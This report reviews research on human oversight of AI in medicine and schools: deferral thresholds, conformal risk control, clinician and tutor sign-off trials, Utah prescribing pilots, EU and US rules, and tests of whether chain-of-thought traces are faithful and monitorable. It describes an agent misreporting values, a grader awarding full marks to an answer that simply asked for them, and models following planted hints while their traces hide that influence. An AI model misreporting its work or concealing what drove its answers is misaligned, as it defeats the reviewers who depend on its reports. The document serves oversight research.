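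The saving is also much smaller than it looks, because a teacher must first grade the answers used to train and adjust the system. The researchers used 796 of the exam's 976 answers for this and tested the system on the other 180. A teacher who followed the same procedure would grade 825 of the 976 answers herself, a saving of about 15 percent. The saving could be larger in a bigger course, if 796 graded answers were still enough. Reusing the temperature from earlier years of the course is not a safe way to reduce the grading, because it made the model overconfident on the new exam.

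An earlier version of the system, *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), automatically scored 35 to 65 percent of answers across three datasets. The researchers considered its agreement with human graders on those answers to be expert-level.

The right confidence threshold for review depends on the model. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that asking a model how confident it was gave better-calibrated scores than the other methods tested, but scores clustered near the top of the scale with every method. If nearly every answer scores above 0.90, a threshold of 0.50 sends almost nothing to the teacher.

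*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier system that chose its threshold by maximising Youden's index, which adds the share of errors caught to the share of correct grades left alone. Weighting the two shares equally may be reasonable for homework, but a hospital would usually accept many needless reviews to avoid one missed overdose.

### When models agree on a mistake

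Disagreement between answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) combines the prescriptions that a model recommends under different versions of its instructions. If the recommendations are spread over several options, the case goes to a specialist. The researchers do not claim to guarantee a limit on the number of errors that get through.

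This rule works poorly when models share the same weaknesses. Ghafouri's best judge scored 0.81 out of 1 for telling faulty runs from correct ones, and combining all six judges raised the score only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. When the agent had misreported a value, individual judges caught the error 49 percent of the time on average, but a majority vote caught it only 35 percent of the time. A hospital could instead send a run to a person whenever any judge objected, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

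Running one model repeatedly has the same problem. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had models check flawed reasoning five times. The models caught every contradiction in all five runs but caught only 42 percent of omissions in any run. For the other 58 percent, all five runs agreed that nothing was wrong, so a disagreement rule would never have sent those traces to a person.

### A statistical guarantee on missed errors

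A threshold that worked on past cases may let through more errors on new ones. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) use conformal risk control to limit this risk in AI-written medical summaries. A judge model checks each summary sentence against the source five times, each time scoring it 1 if supported, 0.5 if partly supported or 0 if unsupported. The system flags the sentence if its average score is at or below a threshold.

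To set the threshold, the researchers use n summaries in which they already know which sentences are unsupported. For each possible threshold, they count the summaries that would contain at least one unflagged unsupported sentence. If that count is k, a threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable risk. They choose the acceptable threshold that flags the fewest sentences. With 350 summaries and α set at 15 percent, k can be at most 51, because 52/351 is 14.8 percent. If new documents come from the same population as the old ones, the expected share with a missed error is then no more than 15 percent.

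Bedi and colleagues tested this on five kinds of document. The system flagged 8 to 24 percent of summary sentences and caught 83 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones. Between 6 and 13 percent of summaries still contained a missed error. A system that withheld whole summaries under the same limit would have rejected 28 to 84 percent of them, so flagging sentences keeps much more of the AI's work.

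Finding facts missing from the summary required much more review. To recover about 90 percent of them, the system had to highlight 26 to 29 percent of the source text for two kinds of document and 62 to 72 percent for the other three. For one hospital's discharge records, this meant about 236 sentences per patient, which may save a doctor little work compared with reading the whole record.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all documents. If 5 percent of patients had a rare disease and all their summaries contained a missed error, the overall rate could still be below 15 percent. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research showing that deferral can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when a model's confidence looks accurate overall, and that such guarantees weaken when the mix of patients changes.

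The limit applies only to errors marked in the labels, and another AI model, GPT-5, produced most of the labels for CARE. When Bedi and colleagues added label errors that matched the judge's mistakes, the share of documents with a missed error rose to 27 percent on the discharge records. A hospital could avoid this problem by having clinicians label the examples, though this would take up their time.

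In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's help. Clinicians working alone highlighted 50.4 percent of the missing facts, while clinicians and the system together highlighted 79.0 percent. A review took about 11 minutes either way. But the 79.0 percent includes facts that only the system highlighted, even if the clinician ignored them. With the system's help, clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. They also corrected unsupported sentences at similar rates whether or not the sentences were flagged. The trial gives little reason to think that the final summaries were better.

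### What doctors do when the AI defers

Simulations of deferral usually assume that when the AI withholds its advice, a doctor decides as she would have without the AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

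The clinicians first treated three patients without AI. In the next six cases, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent when they saw its predictions.

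Withholding the wrong predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than they had without any AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment for these patients.

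The system was given the right answers and withheld every wrong prediction, which no real system could do. A hospital that plans to use deferral should therefore test how the deferral message affects doctors' decisions, as well as how well the system chooses which cases to defer.

### Confident errors

If a person reviews only a model's less confident answers, some errors will be missed even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. For example, if a model is right 95 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence, 50 of every 1,000 such answers are wrong, and a person who reviews only answers below that confidence level will see none of the 50.

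People may cause some of these errors deliberately. When Raikote and colleagues had not adapted their grader enough to the course, it gave full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that simply asked for full marks. Changing the threshold can't catch such an answer, because its confidence is already as high as possible.

A model's confidence score can also measure something other than what the designers asked for. Ghafouri told her judges to report the probability that a run was unsafe, but many gave high figures for runs they had called safe, apparently reporting confidence in their own verdicts. A hospital that read those figures as the probability that a run was unsafe would send many of the safest-looking runs to a doctor. Reading them as confidence, and sending a doctor only the low-confidence runs, would miss the judges' most confident mistakes.

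Reviewing a random sample of confident answers can show how common these errors are, but it finds few of them. If the teacher in the grading test had re-marked 15 of the 151 accepted answers at random, she would have had a 27 percent chance of finding at least one of the three large errors. For dangerous actions, it is safer to require a review regardless of the model's confidence.

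## Professional sign-off before advice reaches a patient or student

A hospital or school can require a professional to approve everything an AI produces before anyone acts on it. To save time, the professional usually reviews the finished product, such as a medical note or a message to a student, instead of every step that led to it. In the studies so far, professionals approved most of what the AI produced, but it is much less clear whether they caught its mistakes.

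### An interview without advice

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a system that interviews patients by text but leaves all advice to a physician. They call it g-AMIE, short for a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot. A consultation has four stages:

1. One agent asks about the patient's symptoms and history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what the patient has told it and invites corrections.
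2. During the interview, a second agent reads each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. It gets up to three attempts per reply.
3. A third agent writes a structured note and a draft message to the patient. The note covers what the patient reported, any measurements or examination findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan.
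4. A physician sees the note and the draft beside the full transcript. She can edit both, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The physician doesn't have to be available during the interview, so she can review several cases together at the end of a clinic. She can also check individual claims in the note against the transcript, but she doesn't see the agents' intermediate reasoning.

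The second agent worked fairly well. An evaluator found no individual advice in 90 percent of g-AMIE's interviews, compared with 71.7 percent of interviews by physicians told to follow the same rule. But the rule is hard to apply consistently. When three raters looked for individual advice in earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80 percent of the replies. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of his blood pressure would be helpful.

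When a physician reviews a finished note, a question the AI never asked is especially hard to catch. Each test case came with ten warning signs that an examiner might want the interviewer to ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2 percent of them, more than either group of human interviewers. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten. Still, if g-AMIE skips an important question, neither the note nor the transcript contains the answer, so the physician has to notice the gap and arrange a follow-up.

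### When the physician's edits made the diagnosis worse

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. The actors presented each case separately to g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had prepared them. A separate group of physicians evaluated the results.

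Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text. This comparison is rough because the figure for full consultations comes from an earlier study. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those prepared by people, probably because its notes were longer. In interviews, they said that reviewing and editing took a lot of effort.

The reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases (93.3 percent). But the evaluators considered the final decision appropriate in only 30. In 26 cases they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the other four they thought there was too little information to decide. Since the reviewers turned down only four messages, at least 26 of the 56 they accepted involved a decision that the evaluators did not consider appropriate. A hospital that measured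 only the acceptance rate would have overestimated how well the system was working.

The evaluators also compared the diagnoses before and after the reviewers' edits. The edits made the diagnoses worse in 13 cases (21.7 percent), better in four and no different in quality in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20, so this is suggestive but not strong evidence of net harm.

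Edits to notes written by people had better results, improving the diagnoses in 20 percent of cases prepared by early-career physicians and about 17 percent of those prepared by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues mention regression towards the mean as one possible explanation. The top diagnosis was right in 81.7 percent of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3 and 63.3 percent for the two human groups, so reviewers who changed g-AMIE's list had fewer errors to correct and more chances to introduce new ones.

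The study may also understate how well the reviewers would do in a real clinic. They had no training in this kind of review and couldn't ask the patient a quick question. They may also have edited for billing or for the next clinician, which the evaluators didn't score. The evaluators approved even fewer of the decisions on cases prepared by people, at 40 and 28.3 percent, so their low opinion of the decisions wasn't specific to the AI. The edits improved recommendations for follow-up but worsened the choice of tests, and reviewers often added advice to seek more urgent care.

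Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses, which makes its reasoning steps harder to check. In one case, g-AMIE missed that the patient had reported pain in the upper right abdomen and cited the absence of this pain as a reason to consider an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer who compares that sentence with the transcript can find the error. If she deletes the sentence instead, the diagnosis may stay too low on the list, and the next clinician cannot see why.

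Vedadi and colleagues write that the reviewers consistently corrected invented details like this one, but the claim is based on reading the edits. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show what share of g-AMIE's mistakes the reviewers caught.

These results undermine the common assumption that a professional's corrections can only improve the AI's work. Once the AI's drafts are about as good as the professional's own judgement, her edits can introduce errors as easily as they remove them. Checking the edits too would be more sensible than telling physicians to edit less, because many in the simulation of patient messages sent dangerous drafts unchanged. For example, if a physician removes the AI's leading diagnosis, the system could prompt her for a reason or send both versions to a colleague. Nobody has yet tested whether this would help.

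### Tutors who approve every message

Tutors reviewed much smaller pieces of work in a trial that Google ran with Eedi, a British platform for school mathematics. In the trial, 165 students aged 13 to 15 from five schools used the platform for seven weeks (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025). When students answered the first question of a unit incorrectly, 91 of them got a pre-written hint and the other 74 got a chat with a tutor.

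The platform decided at random who would write the tutor's side of each chat. In some chats, a human tutor worked alone. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves.

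LearnLM had an easier task than many AI tutors because it didn't have to work out where the student had gone wrong, which is often difficult for language models. Each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, and the platform gave LearnLM that misconception along with the student's answer.

Tutors approved 76.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, such as a deleted emoji. Their edits most often adjusted the pace (44.3 percent of edits). LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had understood, and one tutor said that students "lost complete interest in the question". Another 33.6 percent of edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 percent changed its tone.

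The researchers measured transfer by whether students correctly answered the first question on the next topic. Students did so 66.2 percent of the time after a session with LearnLM and a supervising tutor, 60.7 percent after a session with a tutor alone, and 56.2 percent after a written hint. The advantage of supervised LearnLM over tutors alone was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM sessions were really better than sessions with a tutor alone.

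This result is encouraging, but the true advantage could be zero, and students took the test on the same day as the tutoring. Tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the trial would understate the difference. No students used LearnLM without supervision, so the trial can't show whether the tutors' review improved learning.

### Which messages the error check covered

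The researchers report five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1 percent. They refer at one point to auditing all the drafts, but the error check they describe covered only the 926 that tutors had edited or rewritten. All five errors came from that group, so the error rate among the checked drafts is about 0.5 percent.

The other 2,691 drafts went to students unchanged, and there is no sign that anyone later checked them for errors. The five errors are the ones tutors caught during the trial. The number they missed is unknown, so their error recall can't be calculated.

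Two rough calculations suggest how many errors might have reached students. If the unchanged drafts contained errors at the same rate as the edited ones, about 15 errors would have reached students. If the tutors caught only one error in three, as the physicians did with patient messages, they would have missed ten in addition to the five they caught. Either number would be small for a trial of this size, so LearnLM was probably accurate on these problems. But the trial provides no evidence that the tutors would have protected students from a less accurate model.

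The researchers could easily find out how many of the unchanged messages contained errors by having teachers who did not take part reread them. Even a random sample of 300 would give a useful estimate. Rereading all 2,691 would give the full number, apart from any errors those teachers missed.

The approval rate is also a poor guide to accuracy. In one draft, LearnLM asked a student, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" The tutor corrected the 2 to a 3. The mistake was one of the five factual errors, but the draft counts towards the 76.4 percent that needed little or no change because the tutor changed only one character.

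### Eleven seconds a message

The trial wasn't designed to measure whether supervising LearnLM saved tutors time, so the researchers ran a small simulation afterwards. Six tutors played students and opened new chats until six others, acting as tutors, could no longer keep up.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Sessions at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
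| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |

Each session took longer with LearnLM, but tutors could handle more of them at once, so they completed about 16 percent more sessions per hour. The tutor's own time per session fell from 102 seconds to 87. A typical supervised session in the trial had about eight turns, so a tutor who had to approve a message at each turn would have about 11 seconds per turn to read what the student wrote, judge the draft and correct it.

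That may be enough to spot a wrong number in a one-line message about factors, but it is far less than the 30 seconds per step that seemed optimistic for clinical reasoning. In the simulation, the researchers measured tutors at the limit of what they could manage, where they would be most likely to miss something, but didn't count errors. A school that wants the full time saving should first find out how many errors its tutors miss at that pace.

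### Watching the conversation as it happens

Patients using g-AMIE may wait hours for a professional to sign off on a diagnosis, and students using LearnLM wait while a tutor reads the draft. Alan, a French health insurer, chose a faster arrangement for Mo, the chatbot in its medical advice service. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes how Mo replies to the patient immediately and a doctor rates each message within 15 minutes. The doctor can hide a message or take over the conversation at any time. After Mo finishes, the doctor must read the whole conversation and contact the patient.

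During a three-week trial in 2024, Mo sent 1,265 messages. The doctors rated 45 of them as poor and hid three. They also rated 298 complete conversations and found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6 percent. It could be higher still if the doctors missed any, because each doctor rated the conversations they had supervised. All but one of the researchers worked for Alan.

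Patients typically answered Mo within about a minute, so many would have read a bad message, and perhaps acted on it, well before the 15 minutes were up. Lizée and colleagues report that the three hidden messages caused no harm. The arrangement is reasonable for routine questions, where a doctor can usually correct a mistake by contacting the patient a few minutes later. It would be much riskier for a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance. Alan kept Mo out of conversations that showed signs of mental distress.

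A doctor can also watch the whole conversation live. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) let 100 real patients in Boston chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched each chat by screen share and could interrupt if they saw a risk of harm.

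The physicians never had to stop a chat. They spoke to patients about the content three times, once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. This is reassuring, but the study excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health problems. Live review also saves no time, since a physician has to monitor every conversation. It makes most sense as a temporary precaution when a system is first used with patients.

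After the chat, the clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. But in 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at either one before the appointment. These clinicians were in a study and knew they would be asked, so the share who don't look beforehand could well be higher in an ordinary clinic.

| System | What the professional reviews | When she reviews it |
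|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | A note and a draft message | After the interview, before the patient gets any advice |
| LearnLM | Every message | Before the student sees it |
| Mo | Every message, then the whole conversation | Up to 15 minutes after the patient gets each message |
| AMIE in Boston | The whole conversation | As it happens |

### Reducing review in stages

Regulators can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with a company called Nolla Health, whose AI can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The one-year pilot covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin, as Sunil reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). Physicians' involvement shrinks in three stages, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) in Becker's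 Hospital Review:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 patients. The AI's error rate could still be well above zero. If it makes an error for a share p of patients, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

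p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the table shows the results if the physician notices only a third of the errors.

| Patients reviewed, with no errors found | Upper bound if she notices every error | Upper bound if she notices one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

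An AI that makes no errors with its first 100 patients could therefore still have an error rate as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, the upper bound falls to about 0.6 percent, which would mean 60 errors if the AI went on to treat 10,000 people. A single error among the first 100 patients would raise the upper bound at that point from about 3 percent to about 4.7 percent.

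Errors that affect only a few patients are even harder to rule out. If the AI mishandled a condition that one patient in 200 has, there would be a 61 percent chance that none of the first 100 patients had it, and an 8 percent chance that none of the first 500 did. The bounds also assume that later patients resemble earlier ones and that the AI stays the same. After a major model update, the count should start again.

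An error rate of 3 percent may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would do little harm and a patient can stop using a cream that irritates her skin. Evidence from the same 100 patients would be a very weak basis for letting an AI prescribe blood thinners.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 2026 agreement with Nolla also gives the company a reason to be careful, because Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes. The agreement does not count as a state endorsement.

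### The dispute over prescription renewals

Utah had already tried staged review in a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the company samples about 10 percent at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is a good idea, because an AI that handles blood pressure tablets well may still make mistakes with diabetes drugs. But a 10 percent sample would miss most individual errors. On average, nine faulty renewals would go unchecked before a physician saw one.

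Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the state's AI pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. The referral rule depends on the AI recognising which cases are complex, so it offers little protection when the AI is confident but wrong.

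The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the staged design itself, in which physicians review an initial set of cases and then only occasional ones. The objection has some merit, since a bad decision can harm a patient even after a record of good ones. But continuous review would give up most of the time saved, and its protection would depend on how well the reviewers did their work. In early comparisons of the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians, which Doctronic itself supplied, the incidents found were rated no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to Hooper Lundy.

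It is also unclear what a physician's signature means once she no longer reviews each case. A commentator told Drug Topics (2026) that in the later stages of the pilot, the AI decides alone but the prescription still carries a Doctronic physician's name. The company has accepted that it and its physicians are liable for any problems, so a harmed patient would know whom to hold responsible. But a pharmacist who sees a doctor's name on a prescription may reasonably assume that the doctor has read it.

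### What the law asks of the overseer

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
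- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

Under Article 26, a hospital or school that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Experience alone may not be enough. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's cases had a median of 12 years in practice but no training in overseeing an AI.

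In education, the high-risk category includes AI that decides on admissions, evaluates what students have learned or monitors exams for cheating. A system that grades essays clearly belongs there, but a tutor that only offers hints may not. In medicine, the category includes AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for education and 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

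Under section 520(o) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that gives recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

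The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software arrives at its recommendations, what data they used to develop and test it, and what its known limitations are. The agency also considers urgency, because a clinician who must act at once has no time for review.

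A note like g-AMIE's, which gives reasons for each diagnosis alongside the transcript, would help a clinician carry out such a review. But the US condition requires only that she be able to review the basis of a recommendation, whether or not she does. The Boston clinicians who never got to the transcript had everything they needed except the time to read it. Article 14 goes further by requiring that the overseer be able to guard against automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors she must catch. A hospital could meet that requirement on paper with reviewers who miss two-thirds of errors, and it wouldn't find out unless it tested them.

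## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A physician who signs off on an AI's note can check its reasons against the transcript and the patient's record, but she can't tell from the note whether those reasons led the model to its diagnosis. Step checkers, critics and debate judges have the same limitation because they evaluate the written trace, and the model may have reached its answer in a different way.

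*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from arithmetic. Researchers examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined an ordinary calculation with a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1. A teacher could use that explanation in class, but it leaves out the memorised pattern.

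### Faithfulness and monitorability

Barez and colleagues say a faithful trace must identify all the factors that mattered and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer, though it needn't record every internal calculation.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a behaviour monitorable if a monitor can detect it from the trace or the response more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases set aside for the test. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor; for example, a specialist may catch an error that a cheap model misses.

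Whether a trace is faithful is separate from whether a reviewer can catch its errors. Suppose a model recognises a case of immature teratoma from a similar one in its training data, then writes a trace that includes an invented AFP result. The trace is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the similar case, but a reviewer with the patient's record can still catch the invented result. If another model counts a normal AFP level as evidence against a seminoma and writes that in its trace, the trace is faithful, but a family doctor who doesn't know that pure seminomas don't produce AFP will probably miss the error.

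### A monitor that failed and one that succeeded

Li and colleagues argue that each property needs its own evidence, and they support this with two experiments. In the first, models analysed program code for security flaws. In one model, DeepSeek-14B, the researchers suppressed a pattern of internal activity that correlated with identifying a flaw. The model then changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This suggests that the step in the trace corresponded to something inside the model, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

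A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses using the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. It gave DeepSeek-14B's analyses the right label only 42 percent of the time, whereas calling every analysis correct would have scored 53 percent. Across the three models tested, the jury rejected only 4 of 34 wrong analyses. One wrong analysis was that hidden characters would make a program reserve too little memory for a piece of text. This was false because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same character. Two people who judged the same material agreed moderately well (κ = 0.56), so the jury probably didn't fail for lack of information.

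The second experiment used 398 multiple-choice questions, each with a note saying that an expert endorsed one wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose the endorsed option 112 times. In a test on 22 cases, a GPT-5.4 monitor identified every answer that the note had changed. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the test doesn't show that the trace helped. Seven attempts to find where in the model the note took effect failed. Most of the traces mentioned the note, but nobody could confirm that they described its influence correctly.

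Neither experiment includes a trace known to be faithful, so they don't fully separate the two properties. They do show that a monitor's score is poor evidence of faithfulness. Li and colleagues apply the second result to a university auditing a tutoring assistant. The university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it would have no grounds for presenting the traces to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answers.

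### Adding a hint

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) includes an exam question about a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. The answer is option A, Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. A researcher could ask the question once as written and once with an added line saying that option B, a different immune disorder, is correct. Suppose the model switches to B and explains that repeated infections point to faulty white blood cells. This explanation sounds reasonable but doesn't mention the added line, which caused the switch.

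Afolabi and colleagues ran this test on 100 medical exam questions with three commercial models, all since replaced by newer versions.

| Model | Followed a wrong hint | Mentioned the hint when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

Wrong hints lowered accuracy by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude acknowledged the hints more than the other models did but followed them about as often. A subtler cue, making B the correct option in every worked example, had little effect on any of the models.

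A model might reasonably treat an explicit hint as information from the user, but such hints are common in clinical work. A referral letter may name a suspected disease, or a clinician may state a diagnosis, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, where it influenced the AI. A school could run a similar test on an AI grader by adding a comment that the student usually gets top marks, then checking whether the grade rises and whether the explanation mentions the comment.

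The hint test can also make a trace look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that, in several settings, hints changed the answer by changing the trace, even though the trace never mentioned them. A trace that does mention the hint can still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning.

### Removing a step

Another test removes or alters a step and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the case of a 61-year-old man who has mottled skin on his feet and failing kidneys two weeks after a heart catheterisation. The third step of the trace lists a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, as a sign of an embolism or an allergy. The trace ends with cholesterol embolisation, in which fragments of fatty deposits block small blood vessels. To test the third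 step, a researcher deletes it and has the model answer again from the question and the remaining steps.

Removing a step from Claude Opus 4.6's written reasoning changed its answer less than 2 percent of the time across 486 medical questions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a step changed the answer 24 percent of the time on medical questions and 88 percent of the time on grade-school mathematics.

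A low figure doesn't prove that the written steps played no part in reaching the answer. The man's recent procedure and his skin and kidney findings already point to the diagnosis, so a careful doctor would also keep that diagnosis without the eosinophil count. Basu and Chakraborty reply that this kind of redundancy can't explain the lowest figures. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive, removing a step changed its answer 0.1 percent of the time, which they say would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. This reply is mistaken, because with only two independent routes, removing any one step leaves the other route intact, so the answer might never change.

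Afolabi and colleagues tried a variation that blanks out the words in the question that a step relies on. About 10 percent of these removals changed the answer. Accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points, although the researchers conclude that removals helped more often than they harmed. They based this conclusion on the share of wrong answers that removals fixed and the share of right answers that removals spoiled, but there were far more right answers to spoil. For example, if a model starts with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, fixing a third of the wrong answers and spoiling 5 percent of the right ones leaves it with about 90 right answers.

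### When the trace ignores a change in the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions as well as the traces. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

Across 11 open models, 73 percent of such edits to severity, symptoms, age or sex changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the trace. Keeping the answer was usually fine, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The unchanged traces are more worrying. A model might have noticed the new detail and judged it irrelevant without writing so, but two further tests suggest that the traces had little effect on the answers. Damaging a trace left accuracy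 almost unchanged for most models, and nine models did about as well or better when they answered without a trace.

Most of these models were small and are now old. Xu and colleagues also tested three commercial models but did not store their traces, so the 73 percent figure doesn't cover them. All the questions were multiple choice, where a model can often recognise the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends similar tests on diagnoses that models write in their own words.

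Xu and colleagues call a trace decorative if it doesn't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, and that a decorative trace can still help a reader. For example, anyone who compares the mountain sickness trace with the question can see that the trace concerns the wrong condition.

Writing out the reasoning can also make answers worse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o's average fell from 44.2 to 40.7, and weaker models generally lost more. Losses were also larger when the reasoning was longer.

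In a separate check on three tasks based on patient records, a judge model found unsupported claims in 7.7 percent of GPT-4o's reasoning traces and 25.4 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's. An expert reviewer found that some traces treated past illnesses as current. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the traces showed how the models reached their answers, but their results suggest that asking for reasoning changed some answers, often for the worse. A hospital that asks for traces so that doctors can check them should therefore measure whether asking lowers accuracy.

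### Making reasoning easier to monitor

Tests of monitorability need to show that the trace itself is useful. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) withholds the final answer from its monitors, which rules out the shortcut in Li's second experiment. Some of the tests check whether a trace reveals the influence of a change to the question. Others check whether it reveals the steps needed to solve the problem, or whether it can be used to predict something about the response, such as a false claim to have finished a task.

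*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which proposes ways to train models to write more revealing traces, includes a pair of medical cases that suits the first kind of test. In the first case, a newborn girl has a dark green discharge from the vulva, and the model must choose a diagnosis. The second adds that her abdomen is swollen and that she has no anal opening, which points to imperforate anus. If these findings change the model's answer, a monitor should be able to tell from the trace that they did.

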